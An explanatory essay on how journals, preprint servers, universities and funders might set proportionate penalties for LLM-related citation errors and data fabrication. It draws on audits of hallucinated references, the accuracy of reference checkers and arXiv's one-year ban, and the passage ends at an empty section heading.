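# Proportionate sanctions for LLM-related misconduct in scientific publishing, from careless miscitation to data fabrication

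## What is being punished, who can punish it, and what proportionality means

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that generate text. Researchers use them to draft papers, polish prose and compile reference lists, and some submit the result without checking it. That text can contain invented numbers and hallucinated references, which point to works that do not exist, often with a believable title, authors and journal. Universities, journals and funders had rules against dishonest research long before LLMs, but those rules are mostly about people who make things up themselves, and they are hard to apply to an author who used an LLM and failed to notice that it had made something up.

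In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission proves that they left LLM output unchecked. His examples included hallucinated references, the news site 404 Media reported. arXiv is a preprint server, which posts papers before or without peer review, and much of physics, mathematics and computer science circulates there first. The penalty for failing to check an LLM's reference list and the penalty for inventing data are hard to set separately. A year's ban may seem fair for carelessness, but it leaves little room for a harsher penalty for fabrication.

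### The range of conduct

The mildest case is a real reference with wrong details, such as a misspelt author's name, the wrong year, or a page range from another article. "Even before generative AI, we already had so many inaccuracies in citations," Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Nature. Software that retrieves real papers can still repeat such errors. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found almost no invented works. The remaining errors were small mistakes that the tools had copied from the index they search, and real papers cited for claims they do not support. The term "miscitation" covers all of these errors, as well as invented references.

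A hallucinated reference seems worse because a reader who looks it up finds nothing, but people disagree sharply about how much worse. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) classes the unverified insertion of invented references as citation fabrication, "indistinguishable from falsification", which IEEE and ACM, two large engineering and computing societies, treat as misconduct. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found nearly 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences, argues that such errors can be unintentional and should not be grounds for immediate penalties. The comparison with falsification describes the effect on the reader, who is misled either way, much better than it describes the author's culpability, since somebody who falsifies a result normally knows it.

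Chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary, come next. They mislead nobody and rank above a hallucinated reference only as a sign of neglect, because anyone who had read the paper through once would have seen them, whereas a false reference can go unnoticed among sixty good ones. Placeholder numbers in a table are more serious because they put false content in the results, where other researchers may build on it. Dietterich's example was a note from the model explaining that the data were illustrative and that the authors should fill in the real ones.

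*The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), from ALLEA, a federation of European academies, defines fabrication as making up data or results "and recording them as if they were real". An author who forgot to replace a placeholder table may submit the same table as one who asked an LLM for a convincing dataset, but the two differ in what they knew.

Papers from paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fraudulent papers or authorship, are at the most serious end of the range. The buyer may have done no research, and the seller repeats the fraud with other customers. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, pointed to evidence that mills had earlier offered for sale many of the papers submitted to scientific conferences, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

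This order is rough and should not determine a penalty on its own. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reported that Hosseini regards AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete as a "bigger and more important problem" than wholly invented ones. Nobody can yet reliably detect citations of the first kind. Official labels are of limited help in setting penalties. The European code reserves the traditional name of research misconduct for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and lists both inaccurate citing and the deliberate use of paper mills under "other unacceptable practices", though few people would punish those two alike.

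### Who can act, and what they can take away

A preprint server controls what it hosts and who may post. It can reject a paper, withdraw one, or suspend an author's right to submit, but it has no authority over anyone's job, grant or degree. How much a suspension hurts therefore depends on the field. Reese Richardson, a research integrity scholar at Northwestern, told Times Higher Education that in computer science a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status, and that arXiv is arguably displacing journals and conferences there. A year's exclusion hurts a young machine learning researcher much more than a researcher whose colleagues read only journals.

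Journals and conferences can reject a submitted paper, correct or retract a published one, and refuse the author's later submissions. A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper.

Universities can impose the heaviest penalties because they employ the researcher or award the degree. They can also act on conduct that falls short of misconduct. The University of Oregon, for example, separates misconduct from "unacceptable research practices", which break rules that the researcher knew or should have known, and from "questionable research practices", which merely need attention because they could erode confidence in research. An official with no earlier role in the case decides whether misconduct occurred and how the university should respond.

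Funders can punish researchers through their control of money. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services, which funds much biomedical research, can reprimand a researcher, impose supervision on a grant, end the grant, bar the researcher from advisory roles and seek its money back. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lists these sanctions in *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The department can also pursue debarment, a fixed-term exclusion from government funding, under separate regulations, whether or not it takes any of these steps.

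Several of these parties may handle the same paper. In October 2025 the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published an article on forty years of falling fertility in Hong Kong, by a PhD student at the University of Hong Kong and Professor Paul Yip, the corresponding author. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) reported that at least 20 of the article's 61 references appeared not to exist. One of these references listed Yip as a co-author, according to The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation*. The publisher first responded with a notice stating that the errors did not affect the paper's main conclusions or the accuracy of its data.

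The university investigated and took a harsher view, finding that the student had not disclosed the AI-generated references. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reported that Yip stepped down as associate dean and left the university's research committees, the student faced disciplinary procedures, and the journal retracted the paper at Yip's request. VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* reported that the publisher, Springer Nature, conceded in the retraction note that the editorial office had overlooked checking the references. The same twenty references thus led to a mild notice, then a retraction, then the loss of a senior post, and Yip lost that post even though the university had faulted the student for the non-disclosure.

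Each body also has its own standard of proof. For a finding of research misconduct, the US rules in the eCFR require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more probably true than not. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", as its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). That is a much higher standard of proof, but arXiv only has to show that unchecked LLM output is in the paper. To find misconduct, an American university must also show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly (roughly, with indifference to a known risk).

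A ban from arXiv therefore does not prove research misconduct, and an author whom a university clears of misconduct may still have broken arXiv's rules. A higher body's decision also does not automatically cancel a lower body's. If the federal Office of Research Integrity makes no finding, a university's finding under its own policy still stands.

### Correcting the record and penalising the author

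Some of these measures address the paper and others the person, and the two kinds need different justifications. A false reference misleads readers whether the author was dishonest, careless or unlucky, so correcting it requires no finding of blame. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, takes the same view of retraction. Its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) state that unreliable content can come from honest error as easily as from misconduct, and that the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that editors need not wait for a university to finish investigating, which makes sense only if the editor and the university are deciding different things.

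A penalty requires blame. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS does not automatically classify fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which is for institutions to determine.

In practice the distinction is hard to maintain, because a retraction hurts authors whatever its purpose. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, want journals to retract any paper that contains a hallucinated reference, partly because retraction might lead authors to check their references. This argument from deterrence treats retraction as a penalty, and it would apply even where the findings are sound. David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, would instead consider what role the citation plays in supporting the results, which is the right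 test if the aim is to tell readers what they can rely on.

arXiv's ban raises the same difficulty from the other direction. Dietterich's reason for it was that, once a submission shows that the authors did not check LLM output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is a good reason to refuse the paper. It does not yet explain why the same author's next paper should be unwelcome for a year. For that one needs a claim about the author: that they deserve to lose access, that the threat will make others more careful, or that they are likely to do it again.

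### Fault, harm and the aims of a penalty

Proportionality means that a penalty should match the seriousness of what someone did. The European code requires action "proportionate to the severity of the violation", and the US health department's measures must be "commensurate with the seriousness of the misconduct". Seriousness depends on fault and harm. Fault is how blameworthy the author was, which depends on what they knew, what they intended and how far they fell short of reasonable care. Harm is the damage to readers, patients, other researchers and the scientific record. US officials weigh both, along with other factors such as whether the conduct was part of a pattern and whether the researcher accepted responsibility, and no single factor is decisive.

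The harm misconduct causes is often out of proportion to the fault. A researcher who invents a dataset and is caught by a referee has done something very wrong but caused little damage. A hurried clinician who trusts an LLM's reading list may, without any dishonesty, cite a nonexistent trial in support of a treatment recommendation. Judging by harm alone would punish the clinician more severely, which seems unjust. Harm should still count, though, because fault alone doesn't distinguish a careless reference in a background paragraph from one that supports the main conclusion. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit of invented references in biomedical papers, considers both. Topaz suspects that many of these references are honest mistakes by authors who did not verify an AI tool's output. Topaz thinks correction is "more proportionate than retraction" when a paper has only one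 or two and they are incidental to the findings, but favours retraction when they are central to the conclusions.

Proportionality also requires that two authors who did the same thing with the same degree of fault receive similar penalties, and that an author who did something clearly worse receive a heavier one. A flat penalty meets the first requirement but not the second. arXiv's announced ban is one year for either a hallucinated reference or a table of placeholder numbers, although Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the conditions for returning depend in some cases on the reason for the suspension. A scale that ranks offences correctly can still be too harsh throughout. If carelessness brings a five-year ban and fabrication a ten-year ban, the order is right, but five years may be far too long for carelessness.

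Whether a penalty is excessive depends partly on its purpose. One purpose is desert, meaning that the author did wrong and deserves a penalty that reflects it. Desert limits how severe the penalty can be, and it is the aim most closely tied to fault.

Deterrence can push penalties above that ceiling. If few offenders are caught, the obvious way to maintain the threat is to punish those few more heavily, which makes them bear part of the punishment for everyone else's misconduct. Richardson doubts that the threat will work at all if arXiv enforces its ban only selectively, because authors who are unlikely to be punished have little reason to change. Abalkina welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills rather than legitimate authors, but it can also apply to a legitimate author who did not check a reference list.

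A third aim is to protect readers and moderators. arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and its submissions have doubled in two years (Gault, 2026). Sigurðsson describes the growing number of papers held back for review as a major strain on moderators and staff. This aim concerns what an author is likely to submit next. A ban achieves it, but closer inspection of the author's later papers might too, which would restrict the author less but give moderators more work.

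Finally, there is repair, both of the record and of the researcher's habits. The US rules call the purpose of the health department's actions "remedial". The European code calls for training, supervision and mentoring to prevent and stop unacceptable practices, and allows sanctions for the most serious forms of them. *HalluCitation Matters* recommends checking papers before submission and encouraging authors to correct their own. A year-long ban fits poorly with that last proposal if an author who admits to a bad reference can expect the same ban as one who waits for somebody else to find it.

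## Weighing the harm: how common invented references are and what damage they do

Two audits from May 2026 are the broadest measures of how many invented references reach the scientific literature. Both found a steep rise since LLMs came into use, but their totals differ widely, mostly because they looked for different things.

### The two largest audits

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The papers came from three preprint servers, arXiv, bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program searched for each cited title in two large scholarly databases, then searched Google Scholar for any it had not found. Some references always fail a search like this because the work is obscure or the software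 has misread the title. The failure rate was fairly steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess above it as hallucinated.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, or about 12,700 invented references that month. Other researchers often quote a total of 146,932 for 2025, which was calculated by assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

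In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) scanned 2.5 million articles and checked the 97 million references that carried a PubMed number. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gives every paper a number. The researchers' software compared the title in each reference with the title PubMed holds under that number. When the titles differed, an LLM (Claude 3.5 Haiku) set aside those that authors had only shortened or reworded, and the software searched four databases for the rest. A reference that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated.

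The search found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles. The share of articles with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and found that the system's precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it called fabricated was not. The check could not measure how many fabricated references the system had missed.

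The Lancet audit by Topaz and colleagues probably missed a great many invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the audit found there in more than three years. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could catch one only where the reference carried some other paper's number. It left out the 23% of references that had no number, where one would expect most invented works to be. Its figures are therefore a better guide to the trend than to the total. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high, since it would also rise if anything else made references harder to match after 2022. They ran several checks on this and regard their figure as a lower bound, because their search allows for misspellings and looks only at titles.

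Neither audit proves that an LLM produced any particular reference. Zhao and colleagues can say how many more unmatched references there are than usual, but not which ones are the extra ones. Their evidence that LLMs caused the rise is statistical, though fairly strong. Besides the timing, they found that arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of LLM writing also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. Topaz and colleagues established that certain works do not exist, but not who or what invented them. Practical Neurology reported that they named paper mills and intentional misconduct as possible causes, alongside careless use of AI.

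Invented references also predate LLMs. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* discusses a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. An author who copied that entry would have submitted an invented reference without using a chatbot. A statistical excess of invented references can justify a policy of checking references, but it is not evidence against any particular author.

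### Conferences and smaller fields

Invented references are more common in computing than in biomedicine, at least by share of papers. *HalluCitation Matters* covers all 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious reference to a paper from the field's own conferences or arXiv, and the researchers then searched for those works by hand. They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At the last of the six conferences, the share was 3.7%.

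Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) audited accepted papers at three machine learning conferences and one computer security conference in *Phantom References*. They counted references to works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but ignored wrong years and venues. In 2025, about one paper in twenty at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two such references. Some award-winning papers also had them.

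Only a rough estimate exists for publishing as a whole. Nature's news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, sampled about 4,000 publications from five large publishers in 2025 (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*). The software ranked the publications by risk, and the reporters checked the 100 riskiest by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. The rate in the sample may well be higher, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked.

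The numbers in computing education look tiny by comparison. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a paper for the field's main symposium in February 2027, started from 113,588 references in papers published since 2021 and identified 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. Under its strict test, a reference counted only if repeated searches found no matching publication record and the researchers could show that some of its details were false. Of about 74,000 references that they could not match to the ACM digital library, they followed up only the small share that seemed to cite a computing education venue. Yet 2.3% of the papers at the 2026 symposium had at least one hallucinated reference, close to the 2025 figure for computational linguistics. The low total probably reflects the small field and strict test more than unusually careful authors.

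### Newer models

Newer models invent far fewer references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, November 2026), a Stanford study, repeated that experiment as part of a test of 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In the repeat, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation.

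Some other models still invent references. Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" once the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, so the finding on invented citations could expire while about one citation in ten is still invented. They also found that hallucinations in niche subjects had weakened but not disappeared, and researchers mostly write about niche subjects.

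Earlier experiments don't show a steady decline either. Zhao and colleagues cite tests from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of LLM-generated references were invented, with rates varying widely between models and over time. Naddaf and Quill describe one of these tests, in which GPT-4o wrote six reviews on mental health disorders. Nearly 20% of its 176 references were invented, and 45% of the real ones contained errors. These tests used different subjects and prompts, so they cannot be used to compare models. The Stanford study gave every model the same task, which makes it much better evidence of a real decline.

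However, invented references in the published literature kept increasing while the models improved. More authors were using LLMs, and they were using them differently. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that search and research assistants, which gather citations automatically, may explain the delay. Their data end in August 2025 and the Lancet audit's end in February 2026, before the newest models in the Stanford test existed, so invented references may have begun to fall since then without either dataset showing it.

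If it has, rules that single out hallucinated references will catch fewer and fewer of the faulty citations that LLMs produce. Zhao and colleagues believe that citing real papers for claims they do not make is already the more common problem.

### Whose papers contain them

Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread across many authors rather than concentrated among a few whose whole bibliographies were written by a chatbot. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references are unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which half or more are unmatched rose by only 0.1. Most of the biomedical papers in the Lancet audit had just one or two fabricated references, according to Fortune (2026). SSRN is a partial exception, since the share of its papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2 points.

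So the typical offending paper has one or two bad entries in a mostly sound reference list. That fits an author who accepted some of an LLM's suggestions without looking them up. It fits a paper mill less well, although a mill could also produce a mostly genuine list.

These authors also tend to be newcomers. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and period, and counted how much each paper's last author, in many fields the senior one, had published by the end of 2022. After adjusting for ordinary matching errors, they found that last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62% less on arXiv, 63% less on bioRxiv and 73% less on SSRN, but only 27% less in PubMed Central, which holds journal articles. The rate of hallucinated references was highest among authors working alone or in small teams and fell sharply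 as team size increased.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that younger researchers take up new tools sooner and know the literature less well, so they find it harder to spot a false title. A small team also has fewer people who might notice one.

By 2025 the same authors were publishing about as much as their peers. Zhao and colleagues see a risk that LLMs are helping "inexperienced or sloppy researchers" produce many inaccurate papers. But some of that growth is normal for careers that were just beginning in 2022, and the comparison papers were matched on field and date but not career stage. We therefore can't tell from the figures whether an author is a doctoral student writing a second and third paper or someone mass-producing manuscripts, and a fair penalty would be very different for each.

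A uniform penalty for hallucinated references will therefore fall more often on people with short publication records, who may also be harmed most by a ban. This imbalance is much greater on preprint servers than in journals, so it matters more for arXiv's rules than for those of a medical journal.

### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's moderators do stop some of these papers. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and by August 2025 hallucinated references made up 2.2% of the references in them, about four and a half times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators do not check reference lists systematically, so they presumably turned many of these papers away for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references passed moderation and appeared on the site.

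Journals also seem to miss most invented references in the papers they publish. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. A journal's prestige gave limited protection. Rates of hallucinated references were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and clearly higher in the least influential tenth, but there was no consistent pattern in between.

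The 85.3% covers only papers that a journal accepted, so it leaves out those that editors rejected because of their references. There may be many of those. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 were rejected for fake references. Grounded AI's chief executive, Joe Shockman, said that the company's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions to publishers as in published work. Editors who look for invented references may therefore find many and reject the papers, even if ordinary peer review seldom removes such references from papers that are accepted.

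Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained in the literature uncorrected. Most authors who submit an invented reference today will face no consequences, so arXiv's one-year ban on the few it catches looks severe by comparison.

### The damage

Harm to readers is the most obvious kind of harm, but it has been measured the least. An invented reference makes a claim appear to have support that it lacks. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who works on detecting fabricated papers, compared a paper containing such references to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". But none of the audits tested whether the claims attached to invented references were false, or whether anybody had relied on them.

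Cabanac's own experience was fairly mild. A paper in the *International Dental Journal* cited a garbled version of one of his preprints, with the wrong journal and an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. A reader who followed the reference would have wasted some time. Brett Duane, one of the paper's authors, told Naddaf and Quill that an LLM had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected it two months after Cabanac reported it.

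Small harms like this add up to a serious problem across tens of thousands of papers, which is a good reason for journals to check references. It is a weaker reason to punish any one author heavily, since someone whose paper has one bad reference is responsible only for that one.

Invented references could do more harm in reviews of evidence, which doctors and policymakers use in place of the original studies. Tay argues that the danger is greatest there, because later papers repeat an unreliable source until the field appears to agree on it. This is plausible, but nobody has yet counted the reviews that reached a wrong conclusion because of an invented reference. A properly conducted systematic review has some protection, because reviewers must obtain each study to extract its results, which they cannot do for an invented one. A looser review that summarises a field from titles and abstracts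 has much less protection.

Zhao and colleagues measured damage to the tools that researchers use to check references. A growing number of works that match no real publication now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. A careful author who looks up a suspicious title there may find it listed and conclude that it is real. This also affects the audits. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid when Google Scholar showed several papers citing that title, so an invented work that is cited often enough is no longer counted as invented. Zhao and colleagues also warn that future LLMs will learn false references from the papers they train on, but the study did not test this.

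There are better figures on who gets credit from invented references. The names in hallucinated references on arXiv were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match an existing researcher. When they did match, Zhao and colleagues found that the researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. It is harder to say who loses, because a citation of a nonexistent paper takes nothing directly from anyone unless the LLM put it where a real, relevant paper would have gone.

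The loss of credit is clearer when a reference gives a real paper the wrong authors. Of the 30 hallucinated references in computing education, 17 had a real title with at least some invented or mistaken authors, so researchers lost citations for work they had done. Zhao and colleagues also found signs that the genuine references in affected papers favour prominent authors. That could shift far more credit than the invented references do, but it breaks no rule, and penalties for hallucinated references would not address it.

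Finally, invented references take up the time of moderators, editors and reviewers. For its 2026 meeting, the machine learning conference ICLR worked with GPTZero, a company that makes detection software. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check by hand. In computational linguistics, the researchers had to examine 2,950 papers to find the 295 that were affected. None of the audits reports how many hours the checking took.

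Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of automatically scanning one conference's papers at about four cents per paper. Most of the expense comes from the manual search that follows. Denny and colleagues found that most of the suspicious references in their study were metadata faults, acceptable variants or ordinary mistakes, and they think this manual work is too much to expect of reviewers.

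## Proving that a reference is invented and that nobody checked it

An editor who finds a bad reference can't see from the reference alone how it was produced. To show that the authors submitted unchecked LLM output, the editor must establish four things: the cited work does not exist; the error did not come from a database, a citation manager (software that stores and formats references) or an earlier paper; an LLM produced the reference; and the authors failed to check it.

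Few measures require proof of all four. To correct the paper, an editor needs to know only that the cited work does not exist. Enforcing a rule that authors must verify their references also requires proof that they didn't check, but it doesn't matter whether the false entry came from ChatGPT or somebody else's bibliography. arXiv's rule goes further and requires "incontrovertible evidence" that an LLM was the source. Ruling out the other sources is usually the only way to approach that standard.

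Investigators normally infer that nobody checked an invented reference, because anyone who had looked for the paper would have discovered that it doesn't exist. The inference is much weaker when the paper is real but its details are wrong, since the author may have read it carefully and then cited it from a faulty record.

### How a reference checker works

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly typical checker on 2.2 million references from eight AI and computer security conferences. A program called GROBID first splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue. The checker then looks for the title in its own earlier results, in DBLP (a computer science bibliography) and Google Scholar, and finally on the open web. If it finds no match, an LLM rereads the reference in case GROBID misread it, and the search starts again. Other checkers rely on Crossref, which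 holds the records publishers deposit along with a paper's DOI (its permanent identifier), or on the open indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

Next, the checker compares the cited title with the closest one it found. *HalluCitation Matters* gives a common formula: similarity = 1 − d / L, where d is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. Both studies set the cut-off at 0.9, which allows a difference of about a word or two in a long title. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or less.

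People then have to check the remaining references. Xu and colleagues had 2,530 flagged references, which took 16 research assistants about a month to check. Just over half (1,301) were real works, and another 490 were websites, blogs and other non-academic sources. Only 739 (29%) were invalid. Nobody could trace 603 of these, and the other 136 were real works with seriously wrong details.

Misreading the paper being checked is one of the most damaging errors. In January 2026 a preprint reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of LLM research led to no source. After a reader's question, its author repeated the audit and withdrew the figure. İlter (2026) explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that the original software had read the references from PDFs, where lost spaces joined DOIs to the words after them, and had mistaken pieces of tables for references. None of the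 939 citations it had labelled "phantoms" was fabricated.

For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the PDFs' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. İlter prepared those verdicts with an AI assistant and nobody independently checked them, but a very large share would have to be wrong for the 17% to be correct.

Gaps in the indexes cause false alarms too. The indexes often lack theses, technical reports, workshop papers, print-only books and works in languages other than English. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the first search failed to match 4.9% of references. Before searching Google Scholar, the team cut this to 2.33% by excluding non-academic sources, then to 1.54% by extracting titles more carefully.

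Sometimes the index is wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the ACM's records. For 229 of them, the largest group, the published PDF was correct and the ACM's data were wrong. One record had split the surname Chesñevar in two. Titles also change between a preprint and the published version. In Tay's test of academic search tools, the checker marked seven of the 100 references as particularly suspicious. All seven referred to real works but had defects such as a missing DOI or an older title.

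A dead link also doesn't prove that a reference was invented. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up dead links from LLM answers in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research tool had once led to a real page. A link with no archived copy probably never worked, but the archive is incomplete.

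Checkers also miss invented references, especially those assembled from parts of real ones. Nine of İlter's 13 were of this kind. Two of the nine had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so a checker that tested only the number would have passed them. Comparing authors exposed just two of the nine, because the altered titles often no longer led to the real paper. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker that relies heavily on mismatched authors did much better, catching 94 of 100 confirmed fakes from NeurIPS 2025. But every reference in that test was fake, so the result doesn't indicate how often the checker would wrongly flag a real one.

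### How often current tools are wrong

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, measured both kinds of error by running five tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 were invented or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
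| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the sound references, and it missed nearly half of the faulty ones. The references came from only three documents, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Most of these tools also compare details such as authors and years, which probably explains why they flag so many more references than a check of titles alone. This many false alarms is tolerable in a tool that an author runs before submitting. Badalova and Mayr conclude that nobody should treat the output as a final decision.

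Chatbots were even worse at judging references. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### What a flag is worth

Even a much more accurate checker would accuse many innocent authors, because most papers contain no invented references. Suppose, for illustration, that one paper in 277 has an invented reference and that every paper has 40 references. Suppose the checker catches 90% of invented references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, and that its errors are independent.

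In a hypothetical set of 27,700 papers, 100 have an invented reference, and the checker catches 90 of them. If each paper has 40 references and the checker wrongly flags 1% of real ones, the chance that a clean paper gets through with no false alarm is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The checker therefore flags about 33% of the 27,600 clean papers, or about 9,140. Only 90 of the roughly 9,230 flagged papers, or about 1%, have an invented reference.

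If the false alarm rate falls to 0.01%, or one real reference in 10,000, the chance that a clean paper passes without a flag rises to 0.9999⁴⁰, or about 99.6%. The checker then flags about 110 clean papers, and the 90 true cases make up about 45% of the 200 flagged papers.

A conference could reach that lower rate if people rechecked every flag from the 1% checker and wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a hundred. More than half of the accused papers would still be clean, so a flag would not meet even a "more likely than not" standard of proof.

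The share of flagged papers that are true cases also depends on how common invented references are in the field. If one paper in twenty had an invented reference, that share would be about one in eight for the 1% checker and about nine in ten at the 0.01% rate. Relying on the same software could therefore be reasonably fair at a machine learning conference and quite unfair in a field where invented references are rare.

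Real audits give similar results. *HalluCitation Matters* found an invented reference in only a tenth of the papers it flagged, but the share rose from 5% for papers with one flag to 61% for those with four and 100% for the ten papers with nine or more. Several flags are much better evidence than one, but only if the software has read the reference list properly. A badly extracted PDF can produce dozens of false alarms at once, so errors are not really independent. The 939 false "phantoms" in İlter's first audit came from 34 papers, an average of 28 each.

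An automatic ban or rejection based on a flag alone is therefore indefensible at present, but an automatic query is reasonable. Denny and colleagues want checkers to explain each flag and return it to the authors before review, which takes an innocent author a few minutes.

### Invented references that spread by copying

Even when someone has confirmed that a cited work does not exist, an LLM may have had nothing to do with it. Pieter Kroonenberg, a statistician at Leiden University, searched for a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article" and found that neither the paper nor its journal existed. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reported that it had collected almost 400 citations. According to Harzing's *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), the reference began as an example of the publisher Elsevier's preferred format, and sloppy writing and quality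 control helped carry it into real papers.

Google Scholar's entries for nonexistent works make this kind of copying easier. Tay explains that the site creates these entries, marked "[CITATION]", from references it cannot match to any document. They are useful for real works that exist only in print. Some of the papers citing Tay's example, the nonexistent paper with 43 citations, are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, but Tay warns that they appeared in very poor sources, so the dates may be wrong. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it offered as proof a page from another journal that had cited the paper.

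Errors in references can also come from official sources. Xu and colleagues found that 16 conference papers cited AugMix, a paper on image recognition, under the same wrong title. They traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many machine learning conferences use for peer review. Of the 94 researchers they surveyed, 41.5% admitted pasting in ready-made references without checking them.

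From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of the conference papers that Xu and colleagues examined had an invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. If the older kinds of error continued at the same rate, they would account for about half of the affected papers in 2025. On that assumption, a single invalid reference from that year was about as likely to be an ordinary mistake as a product of newer LLM tools.

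An investigator can test for copying by searching for the exact wording of the false reference. If it appears in an earlier paper or a database, the author probably copied it from there. If it appears nowhere else, an LLM is a more likely source, though not a certain one. Copying defeats the charge of submitting LLM output, but the author still failed to check the reference, since they cannot have read a work that does not exist.

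### When an LLM garbles a real reference

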